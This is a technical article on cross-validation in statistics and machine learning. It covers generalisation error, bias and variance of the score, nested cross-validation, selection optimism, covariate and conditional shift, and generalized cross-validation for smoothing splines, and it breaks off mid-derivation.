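# Cross-validation: what it guarantees about generalisation error, and why it does not cover distribution shift or uncertainty at a single input

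## Training error, generalisation error and what cross-validation computes

Cross-validation is a method for estimating how well a model will predict new data. The analyst divides the data into parts, fits the model to some of them, measures its errors on the rest, and repeats this until every case has been used once for testing. The average of those errors is the cross-validation score. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the score to choose between models and to estimate how accurate the chosen one will be.

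Cross-validation needs only a fitting procedure and a loss function, which measures the error in each prediction, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. It can therefore be used with both neural networks and straight-line fits. But the score is an average over all the cases in the data. It does not measure how well the model will do on new data from a different source, or how wrong it may be for one particular case.

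### Why a model looks better on its own data

A model's training error is its average loss on the data used to fit it. Its generalisation error is its expected loss on a new case from the same distribution as the training data, unless otherwise stated. Training error is usually lower. Lei (2025) explains in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* that noise in the training data affects both the fit and the error measured on those same data.

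A simple model shows how far training error can fall below generalisation error. Suppose the model has no inputs and predicts every response by the mean of n earlier observations, drawn independently from a distribution with variance σ². Each of those observations is included in the mean and so moves it slightly closer to itself, which makes the expected training error under squared loss σ²(1 − 1/n). A new observation is not included, and the sample mean also differs slightly from the true mean, so the expected generalisation error is σ²(1 + 1/n). With ten observations and σ² = 1, the expected errors are 0.9 and 1.1.

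The gap between training error and generalisation error widens as the model estimates more quantities from the same data. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019) quotes the psychologist Edward Cureton, who wrote in 1951 that least squares "fits the errors as well as the systematic trends in the data". The early papers it reviews found that the problem was worst with small samples, many predictors and weak effects.

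### The K-fold procedure

The usual form of the method is K-fold cross-validation:

1. Divide the n cases at random into K parts of equal size. Five and ten are common choices of K.
2. Set the first part aside and fit the model to the other K − 1 parts. This includes every step that learns from the data, such as choosing variables or rescaling them.
3. Predict the cases in the part set aside, and record the loss on each.
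4. Do the same for every other part, with a fresh fit each time.
5. Average the n recorded losses.

In symbols, with L for the loss, k(i) for the part that holds case i, and f₋ₖ₍ᵢ₎ for the model fitted without that part:

CV = (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f₋ₖ₍ᵢ₎(xᵢ))

Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, with one part per observation. For the model that predicts by a mean, Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, showed that the leave-one-out score is exactly n/(n − 1) times the usual sample variance. With ten observations and σ² = 1, its expected value is 1.11, which is the generalisation error of a mean of nine observations, because each of the ten fits uses nine. The generalisation error of the mean of all ten is 1.1, so the score slightly overestimates it on average. The same holds for other values of K. For example, ten-fold cross-validation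 on 1,000 cases estimates the error of models fitted to 900.

Psychologists were early users of the idea. In 1931 Selmer Larson randomly split an educational dataset to see how much a multiple correlation would shrink between the half used to fit the regression equation and the half used to test it. Twenty years later Charles Mosier proposed fitting on each half and testing on the other, which de Rooij and colleagues regard as the first K-fold scheme, with K = 2. Stone credits Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey (1968) with the first clear general statement of the leave-one-out version, which they said "squeezes the data almost dry". Stone and Seymour Geisser (1975) then made it a general method for choosing predictors as well as judging them. Stone preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he said "has a ring of excessive confidence about it". Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A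 survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, add David Allen (1974) as a third, independent inventor.

How close does the score come to its target? Lei presents a guarantee for the leave-one-out version that goes back to work by Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff in 2002. Suppose the cases are independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"), their order does not affect the fit, and the loss never exceeds B. Suppose also that the fitting procedure is stable: dropping one training case changes the loss on a new case by at most ε on average. Then the mean squared gap between the score and the fitted model's generalisation error is at most

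B²/n + 6Bε.

For a classifier with a loss of 1 for each mistake, 1,000 cases and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.007, which permits a typical gap of about 8 percentage points. The bound is loose, but it tightens with more data and a more stable procedure, and it holds for any form of model. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) examines the separate question of whether the score tracks the error of the model at hand (Err_XY) or the average error over all training sets of that size (Err).

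The theorem depends on the new case coming from the same distribution as the old ones. The error it describes is an average over all the inputs that distribution produces.

### An average over inputs

Let r(x) be the conditional risk of a model: its expected loss on cases whose input is x. If p(x) is the density of the inputs, then

generalisation error = ∫ r(x) p(x) dx.

This is only the rule that an overall average is a weighted average of group averages, with the inputs as groups. Under squared loss, r(x) for a given fitted model is the sum of the variance of the response at x, which no model can remove, and the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean response at x. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a version that also averages over training sets, which splits that squared distance into bias and variance. All of these components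 can differ between inputs.

The identity explains both limits of the score. The integral includes the input density p(x), so a change in that density can change the generalisation error even if the model and r(x) stay the same. Many different functions r(x) also have the same integral, so knowing the integral does not give r(x) at any particular x.

An example with two regions makes this concrete. Region A holds 90% of the data, and the model's errors there are normal with mean zero and variance 1. Region B holds the other 10%, and its errors are normal with mean zero and variance 9. Under squared loss r(x) is 1 in A and 9 in B, and cross-validation aims at

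0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

Suppose that in deployment the shares are reversed, with 10% of cases in A and 90% in B. The error becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, more than four times the score, although the model and the relation between inputs and responses are unchanged. A second model with r(x) = 1.8 everywhere would get the same score as the first, and its error would stay at 1.8 in deployment. An analyst could see this difference by averaging the errors in A and B separately, but only if they thought to divide the cases that way and had enough of them in B.

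The reversal is a case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of the response given the input stays the same. Here the analyst could in principle correct the score by multiplying each held-out loss by an importance weight w(x), which is the density of x in deployment divided by its density in the training data (1/9 in A and 9 in B).

Conditional shift is a change in the distribution of the response given the input, and it alters r(x) itself. Suppose that after training, every response in region A rises by 2 units, while the shares of the regions stay at 90% and 10%. The squared error in A goes from 1 to 1 + 2² = 5, and the overall error from 1.8 to 5.4. The distribution of inputs is the same as before, so all the importance weights equal 1. Reweighting therefore leaves the score at 1.8, and the change can be detected only from new responses.

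Even when nothing changes over time, cross-validation can estimate performance on the wrong population. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 brain recordings from 30 people. Random folds put recordings from the same person in both the training and test sets, so the score estimates performance on new recordings from people already in the data. For a claim about new people, the data contain 30 independent units, and repeating the random split only gives a steadier estimate of performance on the people already sampled.

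### Three intervals and two kinds of coverage

Three different ranges have similar names. A confidence interval for the error rate is a range for the generalisation error, which is a single number for the whole population. A confidence interval for the function at an input x is a range for the true mean response at x. A prediction interval at x is a range for one new response there, so it must allow for noise in the response as well as error in the estimated mean.

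Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 cases, 900 in region A and 100 in region B, and predicts the mean response for each region. All figures are for 95% intervals.

- On a separate test set of 1,000 cases, the interval for the error rate is roughly 1.8 ± 0.3, in squared units.
- The interval for the mean response is about ±0.07 in A and ±0.59 in B.
- The prediction interval is about ±1.96 in A and ±5.9 in B.

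With a hundred times as much data, the intervals for the error rate and for the mean response would shrink to a tenth of their width. The prediction intervals would hardly narrow, because nearly all of their width comes from noise in the response. A cross-validation score can therefore have a narrow interval even when predictions are very poor, and that interval does not identify the inputs where they are poor.

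Coverage is the natural measure of success for an interval that varies from case to case. It is the probability that the interval contains the true value, which is the response for a prediction interval and the mean response for a confidence interval. Pointwise coverage, also called conditional coverage, is this probability at one fixed input x. Marginal coverage is the share of new cases whose interval contains the true value. It is the average of pointwise coverage over p(x), so the identity applies again, with a loss of 1 for each miss.

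An analyst who has only the score of 1.8 might take its square root, 1.34, multiply by 1.96 as for a normal distribution, and put an interval of ±2.63 around every prediction. For the first model, that interval contains about 99% of the responses in A and 62% of those in B. Overall coverage is 95%, so checking it on held-out data would not reveal a problem. After the reversal, overall coverage falls to about 66%. If the second model's errors are normal too, the same interval covers 95% of responses in both regions, before and after the reversal.

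| | Region A | Region B | 90% A, 10% B | 10% A, 90% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, expected squared error | 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| First model, coverage of ±2.63 | 99% | 62% | 95% | 66% |
| Second model, expected squared error | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Second model, coverage of ±2.63 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Each held-out loss is a noisy estimate of r(x) at one known input. If the errors are normal and centred on zero, the standard deviation of a single squared error is 1.4 times the quantity it estimates. The analyst therefore has to pool many neighbouring cases to estimate r(x) at one input, and in a region with few data there may be none.

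### Two opposed claims

People disagree about how much these limits matter in practice. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, argued that a model should be judged by how well it predicts cases that were not used to fit it. He was criticising the habit of assuming a form for the data, fitting it, and checking it with goodness-of-fit tests. In his simulated regression with seven inputs, the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. Cross-validation, or a separate test set when data are plentiful, directly measures how well the model reproduces the outcomes.

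Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, takes the opposing view. He objects mainly that cross-validation assumes i.i.d. data and cannot detect when that assumption fails. For example, a model of personal income built on data from men alone may get a high cross-validation score but perform much worse for women. In the identity, p(x) is zero for women in the training data, so no held-out loss gives any information about r(x) there.

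Google Flu Trends, a second example, estimated influenza activity in the United States from the frequency of Google searches. Its estimates matched the official figures well in 2007 but got the timing and intensity of outbreaks wrong between 2009 and 2012. Keevers suspects that the search engine and people's behaviour had changed, which would be a conditional shift, but says the exact point of failure is unclear. The system's good early record was misleading, but the report gives no cross-validation score, so we can't tell by how much.

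The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Breiman acknowledged that the theory behind algorithmic models assumes i.i.d. data. When the statistician David Cox objected, in a comment printed with the essay, that predictions often concern conditions quite unlike those of the data, such as the future course of an epidemic, Breiman answered "I agree". Held-out data also doesn't have to be a random sample of the old data. To test forecasts of ozone in Los Angeles, Breiman trained on five years of records and tested on the following two, and the forecasts failed because they raised too many false alarms. Dominitz and Manski note in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) that the official test data in prediction competitions may differ systematically from the training sample.

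In another of the printed comments, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac warned that a test sample is usually a random sample of the current population and that "things do change". The company rebuilt some of its core models every 18 to 24 months. Yet when Hoadley compared a large scorecard with a smaller, more traditional one, the large one performed better on the ordinary test sample and on samples taken one, two and three years later. The ranking of two models can evidently stay the same even when drift makes their scores out of date.

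For the cases that follow, Breiman's claim implies that the model with the best held-out score should also do best in use, with an error near that score, whereas Keevers's implies that the error in use can be far from the score without any sign of this in the fold results. Keevers accepts cross-validation for well-defined problems such as chess and Go. For other problems, Keevers accepts modified versions, such as leaving out whole schools to predict results at a new school, or testing a forecast only on later dates. The remaining objection is that the analyst must choose the right structure to hold out and may not know it in advance.

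## Linear and logistic regression: which error cross-validation estimates, and how precisely

An analyst who reports a cross-validation score usually wants to know how well their own fitted model will predict. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani tested in *Cross-validation* whether the score measures that, and whether the usual interval around it is wide enough. They worked mainly with linear and logistic regression, where theory or a large simulated test set gives the true error of each fitted model.

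### Three error rates for one regression

Linear regression predicts a response from a weighted sum of p inputs, and least squares picks the weights (the coefficients) that minimise the squared training error. Suppose the analyst has n cases, with inputs X and responses Y. Three different quantities can then claim to be "the error":

- Err_XY is the generalisation error of the one model fitted to X and Y.
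- Err_X is the average of Err_XY over all the responses that might have accompanied the same inputs.
- Err is the average over the inputs as well, and so describes the fitting procedure on training sets of size n.

Someone who will use this particular model cares about Err_XY, while someone comparing fitting procedures cares about Err. All three errors are averages over new cases from the training distribution.

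The main simulation has 100 cases and 20 independent standard normal inputs. If the noise variance is 1, standard formulas for normal data give Err = 1 + p/(n − p − 1) = 1.253. Err_X stays close to this value, with a standard deviation of 0.010 across sets of inputs. Err_XY has a standard deviation of 0.091, because noise in the responses makes some fits more accurate than others. An analyst would like to know whether the error of their own fit is near 1.16 or near 1.34.

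### Why the score cannot tell a lucky fit from an unlucky one

For least squares with normal noise of constant variance, Bates and colleagues proved that the score contains no information about this. Given the inputs, the cross-validation score and Err_XY are statistically independent. The proof is short:

1. Err_XY depends on the data only through the fitted coefficients. It equals the noise variance plus a measure of the distance between the fitted and the true coefficients.
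2. The score depends on the responses only through the residuals, which are the responses minus the fitted values of the full model. To see why, add the same linear function of the inputs to every response. Each fold's model absorbs that function into its coefficients, so every held-out prediction moves by exactly as much as the held-out response, and no error changes. Subtracting the fitted values is a change of this kind, and it leaves only the residuals.
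3. In least squares with normal noise, the coefficients and the residuals are independent given the inputs. This is a classical result.

The preprint of *Cross-validation* points out that if a colleague collected new responses for the same inputs and cross-validated on those, the colleague's score would be exactly as good an estimate of the first analyst's Err_XY as the first analyst's own score.

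The argument covers every estimate that uses only the residuals, including Mallows's Cp, which is the training error plus a penalty for the number of coefficients, and generalized cross-validation, which approximates the leave-one-out score. It also covers bootstrap estimates, which refit the model to resampled data.

Because of the independence, the score's mean squared error splits into two parts:

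E(score − Err_XY)² = E(score − Err_X)² + E[var(Err_XY | X)].

In the example, the last term is 0.008. The simulated score had a mean squared error of around 0.05 as an estimate of Err or Err_X, so its mean squared error as an estimate of Err_XY is about a sixth larger.

The difference can persist in large samples. If the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of cases, the variance of Err_XY given the inputs shrinks like 1/n and the variance of Err_X shrinks like 1/n². Err_X therefore converges on Err much faster than Err_XY does, and the correlation between the score and Err_XY tends to zero. The score's variance also shrinks like 1/n, so it remains relatively worse as an estimate of Err_XY. If the number of inputs is fixed, the difference disappears as the number of cases grows. With 20 inputs and 10,000 cases, the standard deviation of Err_XY is about 0.0006, compared with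 about 0.014 for the score.

Exact independence between the score and Err_XY is specific to least squares. In simulations of logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, the correlation between the two was small but larger than in the linear case. With penalised fits, which shrink the coefficients, the score was also weakly correlated with Err_XY.

An analyst who needs the error of one particular model can fit it to part of the data, test it on the rest, and keep it without refitting. Refitting to all the data produces a different model, whose error can differ from the one measured. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) improves on the single-test-set estimate by also using results from other random splits. One of its estimators is a weighted average of the model's own test error and the mean test error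 over all the splits. The model's own test error gets more weight when its test set is large, or when the true errors of models from different splits vary widely.

They tried this on hourly counts of bicycle rentals, with 80 cases for fitting and 220 for testing. The true mean squared error averaged 17,665. The typical error in estimating it was 2,050 with the single test set, 2,040 with the mean over splits and 1,940 with the weighted average. The gain is modest, and the model was fitted to only 80 of the 300 available cases.

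### Bias from fitting on fewer cases

The score for the sample mean was slightly too high because each fit used fewer cases than the final one. The same bias can be much larger in regression. With 100 cases and 20 inputs, the formula for Err gives its size directly:

| Folds | Cases in each fit | Expected score | Excess over Err (1.253) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.690 | 35% |
| 5 | 80 | 1.339 | 7% |
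| 10 | 90 | 1.290 | 3% |
| 100 (leave-one-out) | 99 | 1.256 | 0.3% |

The score is therefore normally too high. In all nine settings in the paper's tables, the average score is above Err (30.4% against 28.7% in one logistic regression, for example), although one sentence in both the preprint and the published version mistakenly says that the expected score is "typically smaller" than Err. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, also describe cross-validation as conservative for the final model whenever the model improves with more data.

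With a fixed number of inputs, this bias shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of cases, and soon becomes negligible compared with the random error in the score, which shrinks like 1/√n. If the number of inputs grows with n while the number of folds stays fixed, the bias approaches a constant and eventually outweighs the random error. Using more folds reduces the bias.

### Why the usual interval is too narrow

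Analysts commonly treat the n held-out losses as independent when they compute an interval around the score. They divide the standard deviation of the losses by √n to get a standard error, and a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the score.

Bates and colleagues showed how badly this can fail by simulating datasets of 90 cases with 1,000 inputs, only four of which affected the outcome. They set the strength of the signal so that the best possible classifier would be wrong 20% of the time. They then fitted a logistic regression to each dataset with a lasso penalty, which increases with the total size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. The nominal 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 90% coverage.

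Coverage can be poor even when the ratio of inputs to cases is not extreme. In ordinary least squares with 20 inputs, it remained poor until there were about 400 cases.

The main cause is that the losses are not independent. Two cases in the same fold get their predictions from the same fitted model, so an unlucky fit raises both losses. Two cases in different folds get predictions from models that share most of their training data, and each case helps to fit the model that predicts the other. Write σ² for the variance of one loss, ω for the covariance of two losses in the same fold, γ for the covariance of two losses in different folds, and m for the number of cases in a fold. Then

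var(score) = [σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ] / n.

The usual standard error includes only the first term. Each covariance is small, but there are many of them. With 100 cases, a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of losses nearly doubles the variance of the score.

Estimating the covariances from the same losses does not work either. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator computed from a single run of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased for this variance under every distribution. To see why, let μ be the expected loss. The square of one loss has expectation σ² + μ², and the product of two losses has expectation ω + μ² if they share a fold and γ + μ² if they do not. The variance formula gives σ², ω and γ weights of 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. These weights add up to 1, so applying them to the squares and products gives the variance plus μ² on average. Removing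 μ² would require weights that add up to 0. Subtracting the squared score does not work, because on average it exceeds μ² by exactly the variance being estimated.

### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues respond by running cross-validation inside cross-validation, and checking the inner score against cases that played no part in it:

1. Set one fold aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other K − 1 folds, and call the score a.
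3. Fit the model to all of those K − 1 folds, and call its average loss on the fold set aside b.
4. Record (a − b)². Also record the estimated variance of b, which is the variance of the losses in the fold set aside divided by their number.
5. Repeat for the other folds and for many random partitions, 200 in the experiments. Subtract the average variance from the average squared difference.

The subtraction works because b is the true error of the model in step 3 plus noise from a fresh test sample. The expected value of (a − b)² is therefore the mean squared error of the inner score plus the variance of b. The usual formula holds for that variance because the losses in step 4 all come from one fixed model and new cases. The subtraction leaves an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error of cross-validation on a sample of size n(K − 1)/K, and a final rescaling adjusts it to n. Bengio and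 Grandvalet's result does not rule out this estimate, because the method uses many extra fits on smaller subsets.

The table gives the share of nominal 90% intervals that missed Err_XY. Its sparse logistic simulations differ slightly from the one described above. The real data are crime rates in American communities and radar measurements of Canadian cropland. The researchers drew small samples from each data set and kept the rest as a test set.

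| Data | Usual interval missed | Nested interval missed | Width of nested interval relative to usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, 100 cases, 20 inputs | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Sparse logistic, 90 cases, 1,000 inputs | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Sparse logistic, 200 cases, 1,000 inputs | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Crime rates, 50 cases, 99 inputs | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
| Crime rates, 100 cases, 99 inputs | 17% | 9% | 1.46 |
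| Crop type, 100 cases, 174 inputs | 12% | 9% | 1.52 |

The nested intervals come much closer to 10%, though they don't reach it in the smallest samples. They require about 1,000 times as many model fits, which took ten seconds for the sparse logistic example but would be infeasible for a large neural network.

These intervals target Err_XY, even though the score is a better estimate of Err, because the subtraction in step 5 yields the mean squared error for Err_XY and the researchers knew of no similar method for Err. An interval for Err_XY can still be constructed, but it has to be somewhat wider than one for Err. Either interval is for an average error, and a prediction interval for a single response has to be built separately from the held-out residuals.

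### Stability and the limit theorems

The worst failures above occur when the sample is small relative to the number of inputs. There are positive results for large samples, and most of them, including Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 bound, rely on stability. Lei regards that bound's main contribution as showing that stability is enough, without any measure of the model's complexity.

Two theorems from 2020 show that the cross-validation score is approximately normal in large samples, but they centre it on different targets. Morgane Austern and Wenda Zhou centre it on the fitting procedure's average error at the training size used for each fold, which is Err for a slightly smaller sample. Pierre Bayle and three co-authors centre it on the average true error of the K models fitted in that run. This second target changes with the data, and the usual standard error is correct for it in large samples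 if the procedure is stable enough. For Austern and Zhou's target, the standard error must also allow for variation in the fitted models. Lei simplifies both proofs and gives a condition under which the two targets coincide.

O'Connell and Speiser explain the difference with an exact formula for the variance of the score. Each case influences the score in two ways: through its own loss when it is held out, and through the models it helps to fit. Let σ_V² be the variance of the first influence, σ_T² the variance of the second, and c their covariance. For K-fold cross-validation the leading part of the variance is

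(σ_V² + σ_T² + 2c) / n,

and the exact formula adds terms for the joint effects of two or more cases. The usual standard error estimates only σ_V²/n.

That is sometimes enough, because σ_T² and c vanish as the sample grows if the analyst scores a model with the same smooth loss it was fitted to minimise. A small movement away from a minimum hardly changes the expected loss. The two terms therefore vanish for a logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood and scored by log-loss, which maximum likelihood minimises. They generally do not vanish if the analyst scores the same regression by the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. In a simulation with a method that averages nearby responses, the two training terms made up 45% of the leading variance of the Brier score. Across 51 combinations of metric, design and sample size, the measured variance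 was between 0.992 and 1.060 times the value predicted by the formula's leading and pairwise terms.

The formula also settles a practical question: whether to use K folds or to draw repeated random splits, which is known as Monte Carlo cross-validation. K-fold cross-validation tests every case equally often. Random splits test some cases several times and others not at all, and this imbalance adds variance. If each of S splits uses a fraction a of the cases for training, the leading part of the extra variance is

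[ (a/(1 − a))σ_V² + ((1 − a)/a)σ_T² − 2c ] / (nS).

If the training terms are negligible, the score from ten random splits with 90% for training has 0.9σ_V²/n more variance than the score from ten-fold cross-validation. That is almost twice the variance for the same number of fits. About 35% of the cases are never in a test set. With 100 random splits, the extra variance falls to 9% of the ten-fold variance.

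Repeating K-fold cross-validation with new partitions removes only the noise due to partitioning, which is usually a small part of the total, so the spread between repetitions should not be used as a standard error. Ten repetitions all use the same sample, so they may agree to the third decimal place even when the score is far from Err.

### How many folds

O'Connell and Speiser dispute the common textbook warning that leave-one-out scores have high variance because their training sets overlap almost completely. In their formula, the leading variance of K-fold cross-validation does not depend on K, provided the procedure behaves similarly at the training sizes involved. Leave-one-out has the smallest bias of the K-fold family. It also involves no random partition, and it has the smallest variance under further conditions, chiefly that the variance due to sampling does not rise as the training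 sets grow.

Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, reach a less favourable result by considering the worst distribution for each procedure. One of their examples is a classifier that ignores the inputs and always predicts the majority class in its training data. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and a sample of 100 contains 50 of each class. Removing any case leaves its class in the minority, so the classifier gets every held-out case wrong. The leave-one-out error is 100%, while the true error is 50%. An exact tie has a probability of about 8%, which is enough to dominate the mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimate. With three folds, they prove that the mean squared error of the cross-validation estimate for this classifier shrinks at the best possible rate, 1/n.

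They also prove that, for every classifier that minimises training error, the worst-case mean squared error of K-fold cross-validation is at least of order √K/n. With a separate test set of n cases, the error would be of order 1/n. They conclude that no number of folds is best for every problem.

The two results are compatible. O'Connell and Speiser hold the distribution fixed and let the sample grow, under conditions that limit the joint effects of several cases. When labels are evenly balanced, removing one case from the training set can flip all of the majority classifier's predictions. There is a strong argument for using many folds with smooth methods such as least squares, but a classifier close to a tie needs larger folds.

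### Choosing a model by its score

So far the model has been fixed in advance. In practice, analysts often cross-validate many candidate models, keep the one with the lowest score, and report that score as its error. That score is likely to be too low, even if each candidate's score is unbiased.

Suppose 100 classifiers all have a true error of 30%, and their scores are independent and normally distributed around 30% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest score will be about 25% on average, but only by chance, since the classifier that got it is no better than the others. Scores computed on the same data are usually correlated, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

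*Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (Cory-Wright and Gómez, 2025) collects examples from earlier studies in which the selected model's cross-validation error was far below its error on new data. In one, the labels were random, so no classifier could have a true error below 50%, yet the best of 100,000 candidates had an average leave-one-out error of 16.8%. On a sonar dataset, a selected nearest-neighbour classifier had a leave-one-out error of 3% and a test error of 25%. The gap was smaller in the paper's own experiments on 13 regression datasets, where the selected model's cross-validation error was on average 12.3% below its test error for sparse linear regression and 10.3% below it for decision trees.

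To remove the optimism of selection, each fold must repeat every step that learns from the data, including choosing the model. The analyst therefore runs the whole selection separately within each outer training set and tests only the winner on the outer fold. This procedure is called nested cross-validation, a name that Bates and colleagues also use for their method of estimating a variance. With an outer loop, the estimates of Cory-Wright and Gómez moved to 5.8% above the test error for sparse regression and 0.2% above it for trees. Their method also penalises candidates whose losses change a lot when a fold is dropped, and this reduced the test error itself by 5.6% and 6.8%.

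When the aim is to find out which inputs matter, leave-one-out and K-fold cross-validation can keep choosing too large a linear model however much data there is. Lei traces this finding to work by Ping Zhang and Jun Shao in 1993. Suppose we compare the correct model with one that has an extra, useless input. In large samples the leave-one-out score is close to the training error plus 2σ²/n for each coefficient, where σ² is now the noise variance. Leave-one-out therefore selects the larger model if the useless input reduces the sum of squared residuals by more than 2σ². By fitting noise, that input reduces the sum by σ² times the square of a standard normal variable. This reduction exceeds 2σ² with a probability of about 16%, which does not fall as n grows.

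This mistake has little effect on prediction, since one useless coefficient raises Err by only about σ²/n. It matters when the goal is to identify the right inputs. The remedy is to fit on a small share of the data, which shrinks as n grows, and test on the rest, reversing the usual proportions. A useless coefficient raises the error more when the training set is small, and a large test set measures that increase precisely. Lei describes another approach, which is to find all the models whose scores are statistically indistinguishable from the best one and choose the simplest.

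### When a comparison is less stable than either model

Comparing two models should be easier than estimating the error of one, because both are tested on the same cases and much of the noise cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. Theorems support this, but they do not guarantee a valid interval for the difference.

Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, prove that the standard interval can fail even when each model is stable. They compare two lasso regressions with nearly equal penalties. In the lasso simulations, an inner cross-validation chose the first penalty, and the second was larger by 1. The 2020 limit theorem of Pierre Bayle and co-authors requires ng/v to tend to zero. Here g measures how much replacing one training case changes the loss on a new case, apart from any change in the average loss, and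 v is the variance of the expected loss across test cases.

For a single lasso fit, v stays above a positive constant and g falls faster than 1/n, so the condition holds. For the difference between the two fits, v falls at least as fast as 1/n² because the models become almost identical, while g falls no faster than 1/n^2.5. The ratio therefore grows at least as fast as √n, so the condition fails by a wider margin as n increases.

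The instability comes from inputs whose true coefficient is zero. The lasso sets a coefficient to zero when the evidence for it is weak, so a single training case can determine whether a useless input stays in one model and drops out of the other. In simulations with ten inputs, six of them useless, the estimated variance of the difference was too small at sample sizes up to 100,000, so the intervals were too narrow. Ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, did not have this problem.

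A safe alternative is to compute a separate 95% interval for each model, [L₁, U₁] and [L₂, U₂], and use [L₁ − U₂, U₁ − L₂] for the difference. If the separate intervals are valid, the combined interval covers the true difference at least 90% of the time in large samples. It can be very wide because it ignores the noise the two scores share.

Like every theorem above, even a valid comparison of two models concerns only their average errors on i.i.d. data. In the example of regions A and B, where the two models have equal scores, a valid interval for the difference in their errors would usually contain zero and, with enough data, be very narrow. Yet if the shares of the regions were reversed, the first model's error would be more than four times the second's.

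## Smoothing splines: choosing the amount of smoothing by generalized cross-validation

A smoothing spline is a flexible curve fitted to noisy measurements, and a single number, λ, sets how smooth it is. Each value of λ gives a different curve, so fitting a spline involves choosing from a continuous range of models. Craven and Wahba (1979), in *Smoothing Noisy Data with Spline Functions*, proposed choosing λ by generalized cross-validation (GCV). GCV needs only one fit for each λ, and its formula is short enough that one can see exactly which predictions it measures.

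### The spline problem

Suppose yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + εᵢ for n points xᵢ between 0 and 1. The function g is smooth but unknown. The noise terms εᵢ have mean zero and the same variance σ², and they are uncorrelated. The smoothing spline is the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ (f⁽ᵐ⁾(u))² du.

The first term is the training error. The second is a roughness penalty, the integral of the squared m-th derivative. The usual choice, m = 2, penalizes curvature, and the solution then consists of cubic polynomials that join smoothly at the data points. When λ is close to zero, the curve passes almost through every point and follows the noise. As λ grows without limit, the curve approaches the least-squares straight line.

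Training error can't be used to choose λ, because it is always lowest at λ = 0. Reinsch's earlier rule was to increase λ until the training error equals σ². This requires knowing σ². It also smooths too much, because a well-chosen curve fits some of the noise and so has a training error slightly below σ².

For a fixed λ, every fitted value is a weighted sum of the responses. In matrix form, ŷ = A(λ)y, where the smoothing matrix A(λ) depends on λ and the positions xᵢ but not on the responses. Its diagonal entry aₖₖ is the leverage of point k, which is how much the fitted value at xₖ rises when yₖ rises by one unit. The leverages sum to the trace of A, tr A. With m = 2, tr A falls from n at λ = 0 towards 2, the number of coefficients in a straight line, as λ grows. In general, tr A works as an effective number of coefficients.

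### Leave-one-out from a single fit

Let f₋ₖ be the spline fitted with the same λ to all the data except point k. Computing the leave-one-out score directly takes n fits for each λ, but two lemmas in Craven and Wahba's paper reduce this to one.

The first lemma is that if we replace yₖ by the held-out prediction zₖ = f₋ₖ(xₖ) and fit the spline to all n points, we get f₋ₖ again. The curve f₋ₖ minimises the penalised sum over the other n − 1 points. Including the point (xₖ, zₖ) adds a squared misfit that is zero for f₋ₖ and cannot be negative for any other curve, so no other curve can have a lower total.

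The second lemma uses the fact that the fit is linear in the responses. Changing the k-th response from yₖ to zₖ moves the fitted value at xₖ by aₖₖ(zₖ − yₖ). By the first lemma, it moves from ŷₖ to zₖ. Hence

zₖ = ŷₖ + aₖₖ(zₖ − yₖ),

and subtracting yₖ from both sides and rearranging gives

yₖ − zₖ = (yₖ − ŷₖ) / (1 − aₖₖ).

The leave-one-out error at a point is its ordinary residual divided by one minus its leverage. A point with a leverage of 0.9 pulls the curve towards itself, and its leave-one-out error is ten times its residual. The same formula holds for least squares and ridge regression, which also minimise a sum that includes one squared residual per case and give fitted values that are linear in the responses.

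### Replacing each leverage by the average

GCV replaces each leverage in the shortcut by the average leverage, tr A/n:

GCV(λ) = (1/n) Σₖ (yₖ − ŷₖ)² / (1 − tr A(λ)/n)².

The numerator is the training error, and dividing by the denominator increases it more when the curve is more flexible. The analyst computes the score over a range of λ and keeps the λ with the lowest score, without needing to know σ².

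Craven and Wahba justified the average by starting from a symmetric case. If g is periodic and the points are equally spaced, every point has the same leverage, and GCV and leave-one-out are identical. Otherwise leverages differ, for instance because points at the ends of the interval have neighbours on only one side. A change of coordinates makes them equal:

1. The matrix A is symmetric, so a rotation of the data vector turns it into a diagonal matrix.
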